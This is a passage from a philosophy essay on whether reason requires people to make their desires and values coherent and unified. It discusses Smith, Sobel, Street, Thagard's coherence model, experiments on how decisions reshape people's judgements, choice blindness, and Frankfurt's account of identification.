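By this argument, Anna would become more rational if she added a general desire to be dependable to her separate concerns for her patients, colleagues and children. The same reasoning can remove desires that don't fit, such as her wish to solve a research problem herself. Smith wrote that systematic reasoning "creates new underived desires and destroys old".

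*Coherence and Rational Desires*, a 2005 essay, gives one of Smith's examples. A man thinks three foods taste equally good but wants to eat only two of them. Unless something else distinguishes the third food, his desires seem arbitrary. The essay extends the point to someone who cares about himself and his friends but not about strangers. If he can't say what makes strangers different, his desires would be more coherent if he cared about everyone.

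The food example is persuasive, but it supports less than Smith needs. The man could also stop being arbitrary by losing his desire for the first two foods. In the discussion below the essay, its author similarly accepts that a Klansman who cares only about white people could resolve the inconsistency by caring about black people too, or by ceasing to care about white people. Coherence counts against a distinction that nobody can explain, but it doesn't determine whether to extend a concern or give it up.

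### Whether rationality requires general desires

Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, denies that making desires more unified is a necessary part of rational deliberation. Hills first distinguishes being unified from being free of conflict. If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, but two desires can conflict without either being a mistake. A man with five dollars may want to give five dollars to the Red Cross and five to the March of Dimes. He can't do both, but he would be no better for losing one of the desires. Similarly, if Anna stays home for the birthday, she has no reason to stop wishing she were at the conference.

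Hills then considers someone who likes greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas. If he likes all three because they are furry, he already had a general liking and has only noticed it. If he instead likes greyhounds for their strength, poodles for their elegance and Chihuahuas because they fit in a purse, a general love of dogs would be a new desire. It might lead him to like Scottish terriers, which he would otherwise have disliked. Hills sees nothing irrational in liking only the three breeds.

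He compares this to induction, saying that reason alone did not require Europeans who had seen only white swans to conclude that all swans were white. This comparison is less convincing. Someone who had seen thousands of white swans and still had no expectation about the next one would seem unreasonable, even though black swans exist. The dog lover, however, makes no mistake about terriers if he dislikes them.

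Overton adds that even if one set of desires is more unified than another, it doesn't follow that reason requires a person to adopt the more unified set. Many sets might serve equally well, and deliberation might leave some arbitrary desires alone. Other philosophers still side with Smith. For example, Zhang (2021) argues in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* that rationality requires a desire that makes the others more unified and coherent.

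Derek Parfit also criticised the demand for unity. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, replies that Parfit shows at most that some desires are exempt from it. Smith points out that people are under rational pressure to make their moral principles more general and unified, and he thinks the same pressure applies to the desires that go with those principles. This is reasonable, but it weakens the original argument, because Anna would now need a reason to think her love of research is the kind of desire that ought to be unified with the rest.

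### From unified desires to shared reasons

Smith used unity to explain what a reason for action is. On his account, what Anna has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. Being fully rational means having no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and a maximally coherent and unified set of desires.

An agent's ideal self advises her rather than simply setting an example. In *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, Strandberg (2024) recounts Smith's case of a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to hit his opponent with his racket. His ideal self would calmly shake hands, but would advise the actual player to leave the court. Strandberg questions this advice if the player is likely to lash out but could control himself, because it then seems better for him to control himself and shake hands.

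Smith also thought that a person is incoherent if she believes her ideal self would want her to do something but has no desire to do it. Strandberg objects that coherence between a desire and a belief about one's ideal desires differs from coherence among the desires themselves, and that the two can conflict. Suppose Anna falsely believes that she would lose interest in research if her desires were fully unified. Losing interest now would make her desires fit this belief, but would move them further from what they would be if fully unified. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects an earlier step in the account, the claim that what we have reason to do is what we would desire if we were fully rational.

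The most controversial part of Smith's account was convergence, the claim that all fully rational people would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. Otherwise, he argued, Anna's reasons would depend on whatever desires she happened to start with, and something so arbitrary could not justify anything. The requirement had to cover every possible rational being because agreement among actual people could also be an accident, as it would be if everyone alive happened to want only pleasure.

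People's tastes differ, but Smith could allow for this by treating tastes as part of a person's circumstances. Someone who prefers beer can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, thinks this may work for tastes but not for what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be happy to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he opposes cruelty and doesn't want to be cruel even if he came to want to be.

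Some ideals are personal. A man may want to dress fashionably even when he has lost interest in clothes, without thinking other people irrational for not doing so. Anna may hate the thought of no longer caring about research, without thinking that everyone should be a scientist. Rational people would fully converge only if they agreed about which preferences are ideals and also shared the same ideals, including the personal ones.

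Sobel also denies that reasons depend on convergence. Smith had argued that without convergence, people who seemed to disagree about reasons would be talking about different things. But two friends can disagree about whether Anna has a reason to attend the conference even if her reasons depend on her own desires, because there is a fact about what she would want after proper deliberation. Smith's view also implies that if people failed to converge, nobody would have any reason to avoid pain or to choose an ice cream they like, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

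Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once seemed permanent. Sobel replies that much of this agreement came from religious authority, a shared upbringing or the weak position of those who might have objected. Smith would need historical cases in which very different cultures reached agreement through accurate information and good reasoning. The simulations of reflective equilibrium don't support convergence either, although their agents were far simpler than Smith's ideal reasoners.

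Family ties raise a further problem. Anna has a special reason to look after her daughter, and another parent has a special reason to look after his son, so they do not want exactly the same thing. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, suggests that rational people could converge on aims that each person understands in the first person, such as "that I look after my children". This would let Smith keep both convergence and special obligations, but it would not answer Sobel's objection about personal ideals.

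### The coherent Caligula

Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. His beliefs are accurate and all his desires serve this aim, so his desires are more unified than Anna's. If he occasionally felt pity that he couldn't explain, he would be less unified, but most people would think he was a better man. Systematising might even lead him to get rid of the pity because it was the only exception.

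Sharon Street, who discusses this Caligula, defends Humean constructivism, the view that a person's reasons depend on what follows from his own values and that no values are built into rationality itself. She accepts that the ideally coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture people. To make this conclusion easier to accept, she points out that no actual human being is likely to be so coherent. Caligula's values might also seem less baffling if we imagined him in full detail. Even if he has a reason to torture people, everyone else still has good reason to stop him.

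These replies make Street's view less alarming, but they do not support the hope that unity will improve people's values. Smith could say in 1994 that Caligula's desires were defective because other rational beings would not share them. This criticism depends on the claim that rational beings would converge on the same desires, since Caligula's own desires are perfectly unified.

Street also uses such characters against moral realists, who believe that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. She argues that if there is an independent truth about value, we are probably as bad at recognising it as these coherent eccentrics, who also include a grass-counter and a hand-clasper. *Moral Lottery* (2011) quotes her list and replies that her argument treats the possible systems of value like lottery tickets. We know that each ticket has the same chance of winning, but we have no such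 reason to think that every system of value is equally likely to be true.

That reply seems right about the odds. But a realist who says that some systems are more plausible than others is relying on his own judgement, and Caligula could do the same. If one of them is better placed to recognise the truth about value, it isn't because his values are more coherent.

### Smith's change of mind

Smith accepts in his 2024 paper that people can have general, coherent and unified desires and still want very different things. In 1994, he had expected moral argument to make their desires converge. He thought that as people used reflective equilibrium to improve their beliefs about what is desirable, those beliefs would converge, and their desires would follow.

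Smith now explains why this fails with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds reasons for rejecting them that satisfy him. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with contractualist ones. To decide whether either is an ideal reasoner, Smith needs to know which premises are credible. He can't say they are the ones that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he defines that truth as what ideal reasoners would converge on. He once suggested that people who reason badly are guilty of groupthink or arrogance, but he admits he could not explain either fault without assuming the answer.

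Smith therefore gives up the claims that reflective equilibrium would make everyone's desires converge and that every reason must be free of arbitrariness. He still holds that desires should be general, coherent and unified, and that moral reasons apply to people whatever they want, but he now derives those reasons from the nature of agency.

Smith borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite lives off a host, so a good parasite does this successfully. An agent forms beliefs about how to satisfy its desires and acts on them, so it can be better or worse as an agent. The best are ideal agents, who reliably do what they have reason to do in any circumstances they might face.

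Smith argues that if an ideal agent needed only unified desires, knowledge of how to satisfy them and self-control, her success would be fragile. Her desires might change, so that what she does now frustrates what she will want later. Other people might also interfere, unless their desires happened to fit with hers, she had power over them, or she lived apart from them.

Success would be more secure if every agent had two further desires, which Smith calls the desires to help and not to interfere. The first is that everyone should have the ability to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. The second is not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability, as long as that person doesn't interfere with others. Smith concludes that these desires are part of what makes an agent ideal, so all ideal agents share them, and that they give everyone moral reasons.

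Apart from these two desires, people can want different things. Smith now says it is up to each of us to decide how to live based on whatever desires we find in ourselves, which is close to what Sobel had argued. Anna has a moral reason to tell her patient about the error, because he can't make good decisions about his treatment without knowing about it. But her love of research can also give her a reason to go to the conference, even if other ideal agents would not share that love. Caligula has a moral reason not to torture people, even though refraining would serve none of his desires.

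Smith acknowledges that his argument leaves the content and weight of these reasons vague. He suggests that people could make them more precise by agreeing on social rules, or by starting reflective equilibrium from these reasons instead of from their favourite moral convictions. He leaves the argument that this is the best account of an ideal agent for another occasion.

Smith prefers this account partly because it makes an ideal agent's success more secure. But Caligula could agree that he would be more secure if other people didn't want to interfere with him, yet deny that this gives him any reason to leave them alone. Smith's answer depends on applying one standard to agents in general and assuming that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. Someone who doubts that he should care about being a good agent could accept that the standard exists and still ask why he should meet it.

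### What values could answer to

Smith's original argument compared desires with beliefs. But beliefs have to fit observations that nobody chooses. Anna's belief about errors on the ward, for example, has to fit the errors that occur next winter. A unified theory is useful partly because one observation can be evidence against the whole theory. If nothing tests values in a similar way, a unified set might be simpler without being any more likely to be right.

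Judgements about particular cases are one candidate. If dependability implied that Anna should help a colleague falsify a record because he was relying on her, she would probably find this unacceptable, and she couldn't just decide to feel otherwise. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that the method combines coherence with a fallible form of foundationalism, the view that some judgements have credibility of their own. Judgements about cases could then count as evidence even though people sometimes revise them.

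But they are less independent than observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin's worry that what people accept is "fraught with idiosyncrasy" and shaped by history and personality. Anna's feeling that she should protect her colleague may come from the same loyalty she is trying to assess, in which case it isn't independent evidence for that loyalty.

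Emotions and experience can also surprise people. Following Williams, Smith holds that if someone would be pleased by something when she imagined it vividly, coherence requires her to be disposed to bring it about. Anna could imagine a life without research and notice that she dreads it. She could also skip conferences for a year and find that she resents her family, or that she hardly misses the work. She would learn a good deal about what she cares about and which life would suit her. It is less clear that she would learn what is worth caring about, since Caligula would presumably enjoy a year of cruelty.

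In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith discusses a proposal from Thomson that would bring desires closer to beliefs. Thomson argues that many mental states can be correct or incorrect, though some, such as dizziness, can't. A belief is correct if it is true, and trust is correct if the person trusted is trustworthy. On her view, a desire is correct if its object is desirable, so evidence that something is desirable is a reason to want it.

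This proposal would give Anna's desires a standard to meet, but we would still need to know what makes things desirable. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith defined the desirable as what people with fully informed, coherent and unified desires would want. Evidence about what is desirable, so defined, can't independently support the claim that more unified desires are more rational, because the definition already includes unity.

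Realists can avoid this circle by saying that facts about value do not depend on anyone's desires, and that judgements and emotions are fallible evidence of them. Unity would then matter much as it does in science. But realists must explain why human judgements would be any guide to such facts, which is the difficulty behind Street's lottery. Clarke-Doane (2026) raises another problem in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. Timothy Williamson holds that we know many independent truths about what we ought to do, but Clarke-Doane argues that knowing them does not settle what to do.

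Constructivists deny that values need to match anything independent. For them, Anna's judgement about a case is one of her values, and she tests her general values against it because she cares about both. Maclure defends a Humean constructivism that adds a coherentist part and takes account of how moralities developed among people over time. This suggests that other people could play some of the role for values that observations play for beliefs. Anna does not choose her patients' complaints, and she may learn from them about consequences of her values that she had missed. But on a Humean view, the complaints give her a reason to change only if they connect with something she already values. The appeal of unity gives her a reason to change only on the same condition.

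### If there are many independent values

Even if realists are right that there are facts about value, those facts may not be unified. If W. D. Ross was right that different duties arise from different relations, someone who traces every duty to dependability has a simpler set of values but may misunderstand each duty. For example, if Anna thinks promises matter only because people depend on them, she will see no reason to keep a promise to a friend who has since died.

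Joseph Raz raised a related doubt in "The Relevance of Coherence" (1992), an essay mainly about law. Raz was a pluralist who thought there are many values that do not reduce to one. If so, there is no reason to expect the correct principles to form a highly unified system, and making them more unified could leave something out. He allowed coherence a more limited role within particular areas of law, where courts have to settle on a mixture of competing values and keep to it.

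Smith could reply that desires need only be as unified as their objects allow. A pluralist can accept this, but Anna then has to know how many independent values there are before she can tell how far to unify her own. If solving a scientific problem is worthwhile whether or not anyone relies on the solution, then treating research as a form of dependability would distort its value, and giving up research would lose something that matters. Either change would simplify her values, but that is not evidence that it would be correct.

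Pluralists can still agree with Smith about the three foods. If Anna insists on honesty with her own patients but would mislead a hospital about a colleague who will treat other patients, we can fairly ask her what the difference is. She may have a good answer, such as a special responsibility for the people in her care. If she can't find one, she has a reason to reconsider how she treats one group of patients or the other, even if she never finds a single value behind her whole life.

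## How people make their values cohere: a model and experiments

Anna may make her values cohere without meaning to, whether or not reason requires it. Psychologists have found that people facing a hard decision often change how they judge the considerations on each side, until most of those considerations support the same option. Several of these psychologists explain the change with a model of coherence that the philosopher Paul Thagard helped to develop.

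### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, treat coherence as a sorting problem. A person has a set of elements, such as beliefs, values, goals or possible actions, and must accept or reject each one. A positive link joins two elements that fit together, for instance because one explains the other, and is satisfied if the person accepts both or rejects both. A negative link joins two elements that conflict, and is satisfied if the person accepts one and rejects the other. Each link has a weight, and the most coherent division is the one whose satisfied links have the greatest total weight.

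For Anna's first decision, suppose the elements are honesty, loyalty, disclosure (telling the patient about the error) and silence. A positive link of weight 3 joins honesty to disclosure, and a positive link of weight 2 joins loyalty to silence. Disclosure and silence exclude each other, so a negative link of weight 4 joins them. There are sixteen ways to divide the four elements, including these five.

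| Anna accepts | Anna rejects | Honesty and disclosure (3) | Loyalty and silence (2) | Disclosure against silence (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, disclosure | Loyalty, silence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Loyalty, silence | Honesty, disclosure | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Honesty, disclosure, loyalty | Silence | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Honesty, loyalty, silence | Disclosure | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| All four | None | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

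The first two rows are exact opposites and have the same score, so Anna cannot choose between them by coherence alone. Changing the weights would not help. Whether a link is satisfied depends only on whether its two elements are both accepted or both rejected, so swapping every acceptance with every rejection never changes the total. For example, if the link between honesty and disclosure had a weight of 30, both rows would score 36.

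Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem like this one "pure", because whether an element is accepted depends only on its links. They prefer models that give some elements priority, as science does with the results of observation and experiment, without guaranteeing that the person will accept them. If honesty were given priority by adding one point when Anna accepts it, the first row would score 10 and the second would still score 9.

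It is harder to say which elements deserve priority in ethics. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that it is not obvious how coherence could justify judging, for example, that people may eat some animals but not other people. Thagard answers that moral judgements also depend on factual explanations, which observation can support. Such support would help Anna if she were unsure whether the error will affect the patient's future treatment, but it would not show her how much loyalty matters.

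The third row raises a different problem. No negative link joins honesty and loyalty, and Anna could go on valuing both. But once she rejects silence, keeping loyalty loses her 2 points, so the most coherent division that includes disclosure requires her to give loyalty up. This seems excessive. On Ross's view, a duty that is outweighed on one occasion is still a duty, and Anna's colleague will need her help on other days.

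Priority can also solve this problem. If accepting honesty and accepting loyalty each earned 3 extra points, the first two rows would score 12 and the third would score 13. Anna would then tell the patient and remain loyal. Each value needs more than 2 extra points for the third row to score highest. Alternatively, she could divide loyalty into helping colleagues and keeping their secrets. Only keeping secrets supports silence, so she could reject that part and keep the rest without penalty.

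### Why people can only approximate coherence

Anna could check all sixteen divisions, but a hundred elements can be divided in more than 10³⁰ ways. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent division is NP-hard, so no method can solve every large case efficiently unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. One approximation method they describe guarantees at least 87.8% of the highest possible total.

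Another method uses a network loosely modelled on neurons. Each element has an activation, which starts near zero. Active elements raise the activation of elements they have positive links with and lower the activation of elements they have negative links with. The computer updates the network repeatedly until the activations settle, then accepts the elements whose activation is above a threshold. This method isn't guaranteed to reach any particular share of the highest total, but it did well in the cases Thagard and Verbeurgt tried.

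A person might instead settle the elements one at a time, and the order could then determine the outcome. If Anna starts by accepting loyalty, she will accept silence because it fits with loyalty, then reject disclosure, and then reject honesty. If she starts by accepting honesty, she will end up accepting disclosure and rejecting silence and loyalty. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that people with limited attention and memory may reason somewhat like this.

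The network's links work in both directions, so an argument and the conclusion it favours support each other. This suggests that as a person begins to favour one option, they should think better of the arguments for it and worse of the arguments against it. Psychologists can test this prediction.

### A lawsuit and two job offers

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested this prediction by asking 54 students to judge a fictional lawsuit. An investor, Smith, had posted a warning about a software company, Quest, on an online message board. Quest's share price collapsed, the company went bankrupt, and it sued him for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether Smith had acted out of spite and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't. Before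 hearing about the lawsuit, the students had rated similar claims separately, on a scale from −5 to 5.

The main analysis leaves out six students who changed sides during the experiment. Of the rest, 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. Before reading the case, students who later sided with Quest rated Quest's positions at 0.37 on average, and those who later sided with Smith rated the same positions at −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. The published statistics imply that the two groups' changes differed by about 1.7 standard deviations, a very large effect. Three-quarters of the students rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, even though they had split almost evenly over the verdict.

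Some of the students also rated the claims while they thought they were waiting for another judge's ruling. Their ratings had shifted by then and hardly changed after the verdict. This suggests the students were not simply justifying a decision they had made. However, they had just stated which side they were leaning towards, so they may already have felt some commitment to it.

Grouping people by their verdicts also allows another explanation. Opinions vary from day to day, and students whose opinions happened to drift towards Quest would have been more likely to find for Quest. Holyoak and Simon avoided this problem in their third experiment by telling 32 students that Smith had a history of constructive criticism and another 32 that he had a history of harming and libelling companies. In the first group, 28% found for Quest, compared with 78% in the second. The two groups' opinions also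 diverged on points other than Smith's motive.

Some of this movement was reasonable, since a man who has libelled companies before is more likely to have posted something untrue. Smith's past is no reason, however, to think the internet resembles a newspaper. Ratings of that comparison also moved in the predicted direction, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that people's opinions move together, but weaker evidence that they do so without good reason.

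Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, studied preferences instead of legal arguments. They offered 80 students a choice between two jobs. One had a short commute and a private office. The other had higher pay and more holiday, but a 40-minute commute and a cubicle. For half the students, the first job was in a lively part of town and the second in a dull one. For the other half, the locations were reversed. Location strongly influenced which job the students chose.

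It also seems to have influenced how they felt about everything else. Compared with their earlier ratings, students came to like the features of the job they chose more and those of the other job less. The two groups' changes differed by about one standard deviation. Students also changed their minds about the importance of the commute, the office and holidays, but not of salary. In Dietrich and List's terms, the weights that were supposed to explain the choice changed while the students were making it.

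A second experiment, with another 80 students, left out the location and asked for ratings before the students stated any leaning. Those who later chose the better-paid job had already shifted towards it by then. Those who chose the other job showed no significant shift in how desirable they found the features. The two groups had differed from the start, so the students' earlier preferences probably partly guided their choices. The experiments also showed no reversals of preference, such as students coming to prefer lower pay.

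In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon, Snow and Read found similar shifts in a complex legal case. When participants changed their preferred decision, their view of the facts changed to match.

### A moral trade-off

*A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs* (Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham, 2024) applies the same design to a moral question. The researchers asked 251 people in Britain to imagine leading a developing country and deciding whether to approve a coal mine. One adviser argued that the government's main concern should be human welfare, and another argued that it should be the environment. The advisers also disagreed about facts, such as how many jobs the mine would create. Participants rated fourteen of the advisers' claims before and after deciding.

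The mine's supporters and opponents moved apart, and their changes differed by about 1.3 standard deviations. People whose final ratings fitted their decision better were more confident in it. Those whose initial ratings fitted together poorly found the decision harder.

A second study divided 600 Australian students among four conditions. The shift appeared again, including among students who stated their decision only after the second set of ratings. It did not appear among students who read about the country's coal, environment and poverty without having to trade these concerns off against each other, or among those who read a history of pasta. Thinking about a conflict between values therefore seems to be enough to start the process. *Causal coherence*, which seems to be a longer report of the same two studies, adds that the associations between participants' beliefs grew stronger.

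These studies are closer to a decision like Anna's than the lawsuit is, but their main measure combines opinions about facts with opinions about values. A participant who approved the mine might have come to care less about the environment, or only to expect more jobs. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue in *Moral Coherence Processes* that a desire for moral coherence can lead people to deny that they face a real trade-off. For example, someone who thinks the death penalty is wrong might persuade himself that it deters nobody. His values would not have changed, but he would no longer see that acting on them might mean giving up a deterrent.

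Anna could do the same by convincing herself that the patient would rather not know about the error. Levi's theory would let her act without resolving the conflict between honesty and loyalty. But in practice, the conflict might disappear before she acted, even though she had learned nothing new about either value.

### One case against a principle

A judgement about a particular case can also change a general principle, as reflective equilibrium requires. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) examined the principle that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this principle, but most also think it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others.

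In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short scenarios and then rated their agreement with several statements, including the principle. About half of them saw the transplant case as the last scenario, and the others never saw it. Participants gave their ratings on a slider without numbers, so that it would be hard to repeat an earlier answer from memory. About six hours later, 67 of them returned and rated the principle again.

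Among those who returned, people who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less than the others did. The difference was 0.79 standard deviations immediately after the scenarios and 0.59 six hours later. A second experiment, which 117 people completed, had similar results. It also included people who rated the principle only after the delay. If one person who had read the transplant case and one who had not were picked at random from this group, the one who had not would give the higher rating about 67% of the time. This makes it less likely that participants lowered their ratings only to appear consistent.

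About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did. The experiments also did not measure agreement with the principle before the scenarios, so the evidence for a change comes from comparing groups.

Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not think of killing an innocent person when they first read "whatever means necessary". The transplant case may have clarified the principle for them without changing what they valued. Anna's decision that loyalty did not require silence raised the same question of whether her values had changed or only her understanding of them. On either interpretation, the participants had a good reason to lower their ratings, because they had noticed a case where they thought the principle gave the wrong answer. The students who chose a job in a lively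 part of town had no comparable reason to care more about their office.

### Choice blindness

Researchers can sometimes get people to defend the opposite of what they have just said. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to fill in a questionnaire on a clipboard. Half were given general moral principles, and half were given statements about current issues, such as government surveillance of email. They rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

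A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email would now seem to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two to statements that had been reversed.

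Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged transcripts of the explanations. Counting only unanimous judgments, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

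People corrected reversals more often when their original answers were extreme, but they still missed about 31% of reversals when they had answered 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else. Politically active participants noticed reversals more often when the statements concerned current issues than when they were general principles.

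Hall and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that other researchers have replicated it in various domains, and that people sometimes come to like the substituted option more.

One explanation is that people trust a record of their own answers. Some participants may also have noticed a reversal but felt too awkward to mention it. The experimenters tried to prevent this by telling participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. They also asked several times afterwards whether anything had seemed odd, and many participants seemed surprised to learn about the trick.

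These people may still have had moral values. One of the reversed principles concerned whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity, and most people care about both, so they can draw on real concern to defend either answer. Anna could similarly argue sincerely for telling the patient or for protecting her colleague. The experiment casts more doubt on whether her argument would reveal how she had weighed honesty against loyalty when she decided than on whether she cares about them.

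### Value systems that only seem to make sense

Suppose that, a week after telling the patient, Anna explains her decision. She says that honesty has always mattered more to her than loyalty, her colleague had no claim to her silence, and the patient would obviously have wanted to know. Her explanation is coherent, but the experiments suggest that if she had stayed silent, she might have explained that decision just as coherently. The coherence of her judgements now is therefore weak evidence that they guided her decision.

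Her confidence is not much better as evidence, since most of the students who judged the lawsuit were confident even though they reached opposite verdicts. Her memory may also mislead her. In Holyoak and Simon's second experiment, 19 students tried to recall their original ratings a week after giving their verdict. Those who had found for Smith recalled ratings of Quest's positions that averaged −1.32, but their original ratings had averaged −0.30. For those who had found for Quest, the two averages were almost the same. The sample was very small and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, but if the effect is real, people can sincerely but wrongly remember having always held the views they hold now.

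This complicates Dietrich and List's suggestion that people's stated reasons can help distinguish systems of values that predict the same choices. Anna's reasons are more informative if she gave them before she knew which option they would support. The other test, whether a system predicts new decisions, has a similar weakness. Holyoak and Simon gave some students a second case, about employees' bonuses, in which the comparison with newspapers mattered again. Students who had come to favour the comparison in the lawsuit tended to favour it here too, although the effect of the first verdict on the second was not significant. If Anna's decision about the patient changes how she thinks about the reference, the two decisions may match because one influenced the other, rather than because she already had a settled system.

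People may also have reasons to exaggerate their consistency. *Positive Illusions* (2005) reports two studies, each lasting a year, of graduating students looking for work. The students thought their preferences had been more consistent than they really were. Those with this illusion felt better during the search, were more satisfied with the result and received more job offers. The illusion may have helped them, or people who were already doing well may have been more inclined to see themselves as consistent. Some philosophers also think that agents aim to understand themselves. If so, agents would find a tidy account of their values attractive whether or not it was accurate.

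But a system of values can be real even if it is recent. If Anna worked out a wider commitment to honesty while thinking about the error, and it now guides what she does when loyalty conflicts with it, she really has that commitment, even if she is wrong to think she always had it. If the system instead changes to suit whichever option she comes to favour, its coherence is only apparent.

Anna can check for this to some extent. Simon and colleagues suggest that a formal decision procedure could show people how far their preferences have shifted. Before deciding about the reference, for example, Anna could write down how much she thinks the other hospital's need for information matters and how much she thinks she owes her colleague. If her views have changed by the time she decides, she can ask why. A new fact about the hospital, or a case she hadn't considered, might justify the change. If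 she finds only that she has started to lean towards the warm letter, she has reason to go back to what she wrote.

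## What it is to identify with a value

Anna can write down her values accurately before a decision and still wonder which of them are her own. Her loyalty to colleagues may be just a habit from the wards where she trained. Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and Michael Bratman each tried to explain what would make a value like this her own. All three start from motives, because a person can act intentionally on a motive and still feel that something other than herself made her do it.

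### Wanting a motive to win

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971, reprinted in Watson 1982), Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt thinks identification requires a more specific kind of second-order desire, called a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

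Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who have the same physical addiction and cannot resist it. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to, and he wants the second desire to win. He identifies with that desire, and he can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though the craving is literally his. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it weakened. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one moves him to act.

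The willing addict would take the drug whether or not he wanted the craving to move him, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free. But the craving moves him partly because he wants it to, so Frankfurt also holds that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it. Identifying with a motive therefore doesn't require control over it. It doesn't require moral approval either, since Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously.

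The account, extended to values, implies that Anna identifies with honesty if she wants her concern for honesty to be what moves her. She doesn't identify with her pleasure at her colleague's embarrassment, because she would hate to act on it.

### Why the higher desire should be hers

A second-order volition is itself a desire, and Anna could have one that seems foreign to her. Suppose an ambitious supervisor taught her to wish that her research would always come first. She still has the wish, but it embarrasses her. She could disown it through a third-order desire, but that desire could also seem foreign to her, and so on without end.

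Watson raised this regress objection in *Free Agency* (1975). He argued that second-order volitions only add contenders to a conflict, and that a person could be a wanton about her higher-order desires too.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote in 1971 that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has decided that no further question about his higher-order desires remains. Watson replied that stopping there is arbitrary unless the commitment has some special status. If it does, the commitment explains identification and the hierarchy of desires becomes secondary. People could commit themselves directly to a course of action, without first forming desires about their desires.

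Frankfurt answered in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) with an analogy, which Peeters (2016) sets out in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking it forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary if she has no doubts about the total and no reason to expect a different one. In the same way, a person can stop reflecting on a desire when she finds no remaining conflict or doubt and decides in its favour. She is then wholehearted, which means no part of her will opposes the motive she stands behind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes that Frankfurt accepts she may be mistaken, as people can be in any deliberation.

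A person can identify with one desire while a rival desire remains. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance and also feels a spiteful wish to injure him. Once the man sides with the first desire, he is no longer conflicted about which desire he prefers to act on, but he is now in conflict with his spiteful wish.

The analogy explains why it can be reasonable to stop reflecting, but it doesn't explain why the decision counts as the person's own. Checking a sum is useful because the column has a correct total, whoever adds it up. Frankfurt doesn't suppose that, before Anna decides, there is a similar fact about which desire is really hers. She might also be free of doubt only because her supervisor trained her not to have any. In a passage that Peeters quotes, Frankfurt writes that a person "in making a decision with which he identifies, constitutes himself". If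 a decision makes a desire someone's own only when he identifies with the decision, we still need to know what it is to identify with a decision.

In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt tried to end the regress with satisfaction, which he defined as a state of the whole mind in which the person has no tendency to change its condition. If Anna wants honesty to move her, and has no tendency to change this, then she identifies with honesty. Satisfaction is only the absence of such a tendency, not a further desire or decision, so it adds no new attitude for a still higher desire to endorse.

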